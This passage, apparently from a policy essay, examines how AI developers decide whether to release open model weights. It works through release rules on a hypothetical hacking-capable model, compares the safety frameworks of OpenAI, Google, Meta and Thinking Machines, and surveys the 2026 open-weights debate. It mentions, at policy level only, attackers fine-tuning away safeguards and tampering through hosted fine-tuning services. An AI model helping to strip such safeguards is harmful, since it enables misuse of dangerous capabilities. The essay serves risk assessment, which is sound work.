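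Inkling's card reports that the company used refusal-suppressed variants but omits their scores. Readers can't tell whether the variants scored 2 points below the best open model or 20, so they have to take the company's word that the difference was acceptable.

Developers may also share results with only a few outsiders. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares model reports with a disclosure framework called STREAM, notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with particular organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. A short public model card is therefore weak evidence that testing was limited. Similarly, Casper and colleagues found that most reports on frontier open-weight models contain no tampering tests, but developers may have run tests they did not report.

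Developers have decent reasons to withhold some of this material. A detailed recipe for raising a model's score on weapons questions would help the attacker it was meant to simulate. But publishing the budget, the kinds of modification tried and the resulting scores on broad benchmarks would help an attacker very little. A developer that didn't try a modification could state that in one sentence of the card.

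An unpublished test gives people outside the company almost no more evidence than a test that was never run. Neither can support a public claim that the model stays harmless after fine-tuning. But they suggest different things about the developer, so critics should establish that a company skipped a test before accusing it of doing so.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of these assessments compare a new model with other models, so their results depend on how fast the others improve. Kili Technology cites Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight language models were about four months behind the most capable closed models during the first five months of 2026.

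The estimate summarises many skills in one number. The scores in the Inkling card show how much the gap varies from test to test. Those scores are from July 2026 and don't include Kimi K3.

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | GLM-5.2, 82.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.5% | 6.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 80.6% | Claude Fable 5, 95.0% | 14.4 |
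| SWE-bench Pro, harder software repair | GLM-5.2, 62.1% | Claude Fable 5, 80.0% | 17.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified, factual recall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 57.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.3% | 20.3 |

The points can't be converted into months, since a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on another. But they are a reason not to apply the four-month figure to a particular danger. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report of April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working exploits without human guidance. If the general lag applied to hacking, an open model would have been expected to match that ability around August. Only a test of hacking could show whether one had, and it would have to include fine-tuned models.

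That last condition matters because the lag compares models as released. Suppose that open models trail closed ones by L months, that their scores rise by r points a month, and that fine-tuning adds g points to an open model. The tuned model then trails the closed frontier by

L − g/r months.

If the lag is four months, scores rise 3 points a month and fine-tuning adds 6 points, the remaining lag is two months. A gain of 12 points would remove it. The figures for the monthly rise (r) and the fine-tuning gain (g) are invented, and real progress is less steady, but gains of that size are realistic. In the Inkling card's table, Kimi K2.6 scores 20 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Cursor's own training of K2.5 added 22 points, possibly on a different version of the benchmark. If the figures are roughly comparable, an outsider's training raised the score about as much as the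 developer's next release did.

How quickly a reassuring result goes out of date depends on what it claims. The claim that a model adds little to what people can already download usually becomes more likely to hold over time, because better open models appear. For example, gpt-oss-120b's 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified was respectable in August 2025, but a year later Muse Glimmer reached 76.0% with about a quarter of the parameters.

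Claims that open models can't do something go out of date quickly. The closed model o3, OpenAI's main comparison for gpt-oss, scored 69.1% on the same software test. Muse Glimmer has passed that score, and Meta offers compressed versions that fit in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory with an average loss of about 1% across 15 benchmarks. Different scaffolds and memorised solutions may explain some of the difference, and repairing software is a different skill from hacking or biology. Still, within a year, a level of agentic skill that OpenAI had sold only through its own servers became available on a home computer.

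A finding that no open model has a dangerous ability should therefore include the date of the test. If closed models already have the ability, the four-month estimate is a reason to repeat the test within a few months, and sooner if someone publishes a good training recipe. If closed models don't have it yet, the finding may hold for longer, because a closed model has to acquire the ability first and an open one then has to catch up. Catching up could be quick if the open model lacks only practice.

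## Rules for turning the results into a release decision

Two developers can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about publishing it because they use different release rules. One may publish any model that scores below a fixed limit, while the other may publish any model that is only slightly more capable than those people can already download.

### Five rules applied to one model

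Suppose a developer tests a general model on a set of long hacking tasks. The model completes 12% of them as shipped and 31% after a modest fine-tuning run. The developer forecasts that someone with the full attacker budget could reach 45%, and is 90% confident that the true figure is between 35% and 60%. The developer has decided in advance that a model able to complete 50% would be too dangerous to publish.

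The best open model already available completes 20% of the tasks without fine-tuning and 43% after fine-tuning with the same attacker budget. The developer will accept a release that raises the best available score by up to 5 percentage points.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The shipped score must be below the limit | 12% against 50% | Publish |
| The tuned score must be below the limit | 31% against 50% | Publish |
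| The upper end of the forecast must be below the limit | 60% against 50% | Withhold |
| The forecast may be at most 5 points above the existing model, tuned | 45 − 43 = 2 points | Publish |
| The same rule, with the existing model left untuned | 45 − 20 = 25 points | Withhold |
| Expected benefit must exceed expected harm | $150 million against $127 million | Publish, narrowly |

A limit on the shipped score makes sense only if nobody will modify the model, or if modifying it barely raises the score. The developer has already raised the score by 19 points in its own run, so basing the decision on the shipped score of 12% would ignore that evidence.

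Setting a maximum score for the fine-tuned model assumes that no attacker will get more capability out of it than the evaluator did. It also gives developers an incentive to test weakly, because a developer who spends less on fine-tuning gets a lower score and passes more easily.

Using the upper end of the forecast reverses that incentive if someone independent checks the range. A short, cheap run gives a wide range, whose upper end is more likely to exceed the limit. If a longer run narrowed the range to 40–48%, the developer could release the model. But this rule also blocks some models that are probably acceptable. If the errors above 45% follow a bell curve, the chance that the model's ceiling is above 50% is only about 29%. Withholding the model at those odds is reasonable if the limit marks the point where many people could die, since nobody can recall the weights. It is harder to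 defend if the limit marks a moderate rise in ordinary fraud.

The marginal rule assumes that attackers can already get the existing model and would use it. They could also tune it, so the right baseline is its tuned score of 43%. The new model is forecast to score 2 points higher after tuning. If the existing model is left untuned, as Wallace and colleagues left the rivals of gpt-oss, the increase appears to be 25 points and the verdict is reversed. Comparing both models as shipped makes the new one look 8 points worse (12% against 20%).

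Even with the right baseline, the marginal verdict is less certain than it looks. The same bell curve gives about a 37% chance that the new model is really more than 5 points ahead. A 5-point allowance is also close to the noise in the tests, since Wallace's team reports confidence intervals several points wide on some evaluations, especially the agentic hacking ones.

To compare expected harm with expected benefit, the developer has to put both in the same units. Suppose that publishing the weights would bring benefits worth $150 million. Suppose also that it would cause $400 million of additional harm if the ceiling is above 50%, and $10 million if it is below. With the chance of exceeding the limit rounded to 30%,

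expected harm = 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 10 = $127 million.

Changing the $400 million to $500 million raises the expected harm to $157 million and reverses the decision. Nobody can estimate the damage from future hacking that precisely, so the calculation can't settle a close case. It is more useful for comparing an open release with the alternatives, because the same guesses then apply to every option.

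### Marginal risk and the ratchet

One weakness of the marginal rule is that small increases can add up over several releases. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that, when tuned, scores 5 points higher than the last. Every release passes, because each developer compares its model only with the one just before it. If the best open model starts at 43%, the second release reaches 53% and already exceeds the 50% limit. The fifth reaches 68%, which is 25 points more than attackers could reach at the start.

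In the gpt-oss paper, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could bring the public frontier to OpenAI's High or Critical level even if no single release is a large step. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The warning also applies to OpenAI's own case for releasing gpt-oss, which rested partly on how little the model added to existing open models.

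Developers could stop the ratchet by measuring every increase from a fixed starting point, such as the best open model on 1 January. If the total allowance for the year were 5 points, the first release in the example would use it up and the other four would have to wait. But this approach requires rival companies to coordinate, and it rewards whoever publishes first. An absolute limit is simpler because each developer can apply it alone, and in the example it would have stopped the second release.

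The main objection to an absolute limit is that withholding a model prevents little harm if others already match it, yet still deprives honest users of a useful model. Attackers who can't download the invented model can tune the existing one to 43%, which is 2 points below the central forecast for the invented model. And if a less careful company publishes a model that reaches 55%, a limit of 50% restrains only the careful companies.

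This objection is strong when the rival model is already public and equally easy to run and tune. Wallace's team compared models by their scores alone, but acknowledged that ease of fine-tuning or a lower rate of false answers could also make one model more useful to an attacker. The objection is weak when the rival model is only expected, because two companies could each justify a dangerous release by pointing to the other's plans. It can't justify a release by the first company to exceed the limit.

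A developer could combine the two rules by withholding any model whose forecast range extends above the limit, unless people can already download a model that reaches the same level with the same budget. The exception would not cover the hypothetical model, which might reach 60% while the existing one reaches 43%. The developer would have to narrow the forecast or choose something short of full release.

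### What developers have committed themselves to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mainly uses absolute limits. If a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The company aims to test for every capability that the adversary in its threat model could draw out, and gives "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example. It also lists releasing the weights as a change that can require reassessing an existing model.

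When OpenAI published this version, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He seems to be right about models that OpenAI adapts itself. Under a footnote, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High level ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly. The requirement to fine-tune before an open release remains. But the footnote relies on the assumption that fine-tuning a safe model usually produces another safe model, and that assumption needs testing for a model without agentic training.

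Most of OpenAI's listed safeguards against malicious users depend on keeping the weights private. They include usage monitoring, access limited to trusted people, and refusals that withstand jailbreaks. A score at the High level after fine-tuning would therefore seem to rule out an open release, unless OpenAI had a safeguard that survived fine-tuning.

To show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, OpenAI can argue that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. For an open model, that argument has to cover versions that other people have trained further. Yet OpenAI sets no limit for long-range autonomy, which it classes as a research subject rather than one of its three tracked fields. A developer following the same policy could publish a model that fine-tuning turns into a much better general agent, provided that the tuned model stayed below High in the tracked fields.

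OpenAI also narrowly allows for marginal risk. If another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It has to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. An open release could hardly meet the last condition if the other model was open too, because a downloader can remove most safeguards from either model.

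These rules may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

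Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the company more room to publish. Google accepts any model that stays below its capability levels. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google can still deploy it if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and may consider whether other public models with few protections are as capable. It can also accept weaker security for the weights if the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Google thus combines an absolute limit with a marginal comparison and a weighing of benefits, but it gives no figures for either judgement and does not address the ratchet in the marginal comparison.

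In its tests, Google tries to apply suitable scaffolds, extra computing and "other augmentations" to estimate what people will build with the model. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but Google doesn't name it there. For AI research capabilities, Google accepts that outsiders may work harder than a tester to bring out a capability, but argues that few will put much more effort into AI research than Google itself, so its own progress is a useful guide. A company that had trained its own agents hard could make a similar argument about agentic training. The argument would not work for a developer that had deliberately left that training out.

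Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* compares each frontier model with a "reference class" of similar models throughout development. Its main test is whether the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic threat, and Meta usually evaluates a version without safety protections. Meta considers how people might enhance the model's capabilities, and aims for an upper bound on risk by testing with the scaffolds and tools available in the planned deployment. For an open release, those tools should include training software. Meta also promises to update its published assessment when it turns a closed model into an open one. This is useful because the closed model's assessment may rely on controls that no longer apply once the weights are published.

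Thinking Machines describes release as a series of stages instead of a single decision. At each stage, it would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, and what it learned would inform the next stage. Its release decision for Inkling was mainly about marginal risk, but it says that finding a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also asks what happens when someone removes a model's guardrails.

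| Policy | Main basis for the decision | Treatment of modified versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Absolute capability levels, with a narrow exception for rivals' releases | Fine-tuning in tests before an open release |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Capability levels, then remaining risk, other public models and benefits | "Other augmentations" in tests |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic threat | Possible enhancements, including scaffolds and tools |
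| Thinking Machines, staged releases | Marginal risk and the readiness of defenders | Removal of guardrails and ease of customisation |

None of the four policies specifies the size of an attacker's budget, so two developers could follow the same policy and reach different decisions. In the hypothetical case, a developer who stopped fine-tuning the model at 31% could still claim to have followed OpenAI's instruction to fine-tune.

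### Legal duties

The laws in force leave most of the decision to the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI defines its own risk tiers in the document and has to judge for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The legal document defines harm much more broadly than the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's voluntary policy. The framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A developer could therefore need a stricter limit for legal purposes than for its own policy, even with the same test results.

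The governance framework also has tiers for loss of control, based partly on how autonomously a model can work. The lowest tier includes models that reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but they cover general agency, which is not one of the tracked fields in the voluntary policy.

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on them. It reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That practice resembles the rule based on the upper end of the forecast, and under it the developer in the invented case would withhold the weights.

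The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that might make that reasoning fail. For an open model, fine-tuning by outsiders is an obvious condition to record. A developer who recorded it would have to explain whether the safety argument still holds when someone trains the model to act as an agent.

The elicitation standard in the EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring tests of modified versions. California's act requires developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

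### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The political debate has mostly been about whether governments should restrict open models at all. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it intensified after the release of Kimi K3, when the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers.

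Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the industry's letter of 24 July. CBS News counted more than 70 companies behind the letter, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. They argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, prevent customers from becoming dependent on one supplier, and keep prices down through competition. They also say that closed models are not safe by default, because someone can break into them and outsiders may not see when they fail, and that if a few closed models run everything, a failure in one affects a great many people.

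The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and say that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but a harm demonstrated after open weights are released comes too late to change the release decision. The harm would have to be demonstrated before release, by testing fine-tuned versions.

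Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar case in August, when he called for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete with Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei opposes a ban in the position he wrote for Anthropic, published on 27 July. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

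Amodei mainly disagrees with the letter about defence. The signatories expect wide access to help defenders at least as much as attackers. He thinks biology may be different, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wants to settle such questions in advance by testing, but acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

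Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open ones. That is a reason to check their factual claims, but it doesn't show that either side is wrong. Neither has said how to turn a test result into a decision. Under Amodei's proposal, a regulator could test the invented model as shipped, get a result of 12% and approve it. The signatories could support evaluation and still object to withholding a model because of a forecast of what someone might turn it into.

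Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once a model's weights are open, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless". If he is right, a developer should test the model without its safeguards and base the release decision on what it can do. His argument is a reason not to publish only if those capabilities are dangerous.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position and recommends waiting. It predicts that open release won't last, but argues that fighting to restrict it now would fail and use up political support that AI safety advocates need elsewhere. Criminals would probably cause a limited disaster first, and governments would then act before anything much worse happened. Closed models are about six months ahead, which should also give some warning.

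The essay concedes the best objection to waiting for a warning, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack before a large one is possible. Another objection is that restrictions adopted after a disaster can stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. The companies that retrained Qwen and Kimi also made them much better agents, which counts against the essay's claim that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it, though few of them could build the next frontier model. Waiting for a warning is therefore safer for the country as a whole than for a single developer, whose model may become dangerous only after someone else has trained it further.

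### Between publishing and refusing

A developer who isn't ready to publish can delay the release, host the model, publish a smaller one, or train a new one on filtered data.

Delay is most valuable when it pays for better evidence. In the invented case, publishing immediately has an expected net benefit of $23 million ($150 million minus $127 million). Suppose that two months of further training would cost $1 million, reduce the benefit of a later release by $10 million, and reveal whether the ceiling is above 50%. There is a 30% chance that the developer then withholds the model and gains nothing. Otherwise it publishes, with a benefit of $140 million and $10 million of harm. The expected value of waiting is

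0.7 × (140 − 10) − 1 = $90 million.

A real test would be less conclusive but could still be worth waiting for. Delay can also give defenders time to repair flaws, and Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. Waiting achieves little if nobody uses the time to test the model or repair flaws. The developer should also redo the forecast before publishing, because the same budget will buy an attacker more training by then.

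Hosting the model gives the public much of the benefit while the developer keeps control. Thinking Machines lists monitored access, fine-tuning on the developer's servers and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages. CBS News reports that Anthropic detected people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

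Hosted fine-tuning also helps a developer who is unsure about the fine-tuning gap, because the developer can see how much the model improves when customers train it with recipes the developer might never have tried. If a software company raises the score from 12% to 50% on the developer's servers, the developer learns, while the weights are still private, that the forecast of 45% was too low. Customers may not attempt anything dangerous, though, so ordinary use can't replace a test aimed at the worst case. Casper and colleagues note that several studies showed how to tamper with models through hosted fine-tuning services, so the developer also needs to monitor the hosting.

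Hosting leaves customers dependent on the company and its government. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an American order of 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Customers with downloaded weights could have kept working. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the episode made the fear of government restrictions expressed in the letter reasonable. However, a developer worried about an undiscovered danger might prefer to host its model so that it can turn the model off, as Anthropic did.

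Publishing a smaller model is a reasonable compromise if it really has a lower ceiling. Suppose a smaller version of the invented model has a forecast of 32%, with a range from 25% to 42%. Even the upper end is within the limit and below the existing model's 43%. The developer still has to test the smaller model separately. This option may not last either, because Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

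Developers have to filter the training data much earlier, because fixing a problem found in the finished model would mean training it again. Casper's team warn that poor filtering may become apparent only at the end of a long training run. In one case they describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that people can get around filtering by adding the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or while using the model.

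Filtering training data is better suited to removing specialised knowledge than agentic skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but skills such as reading an error message and trying again are part of ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as offensive from defensive hacking. A developer could also remove records of agents at work, but outsiders can generate such records with other open models. The invented model's danger comes from its persistence at long hacking tasks, so the better choice is to test it further while offering only hosted access.
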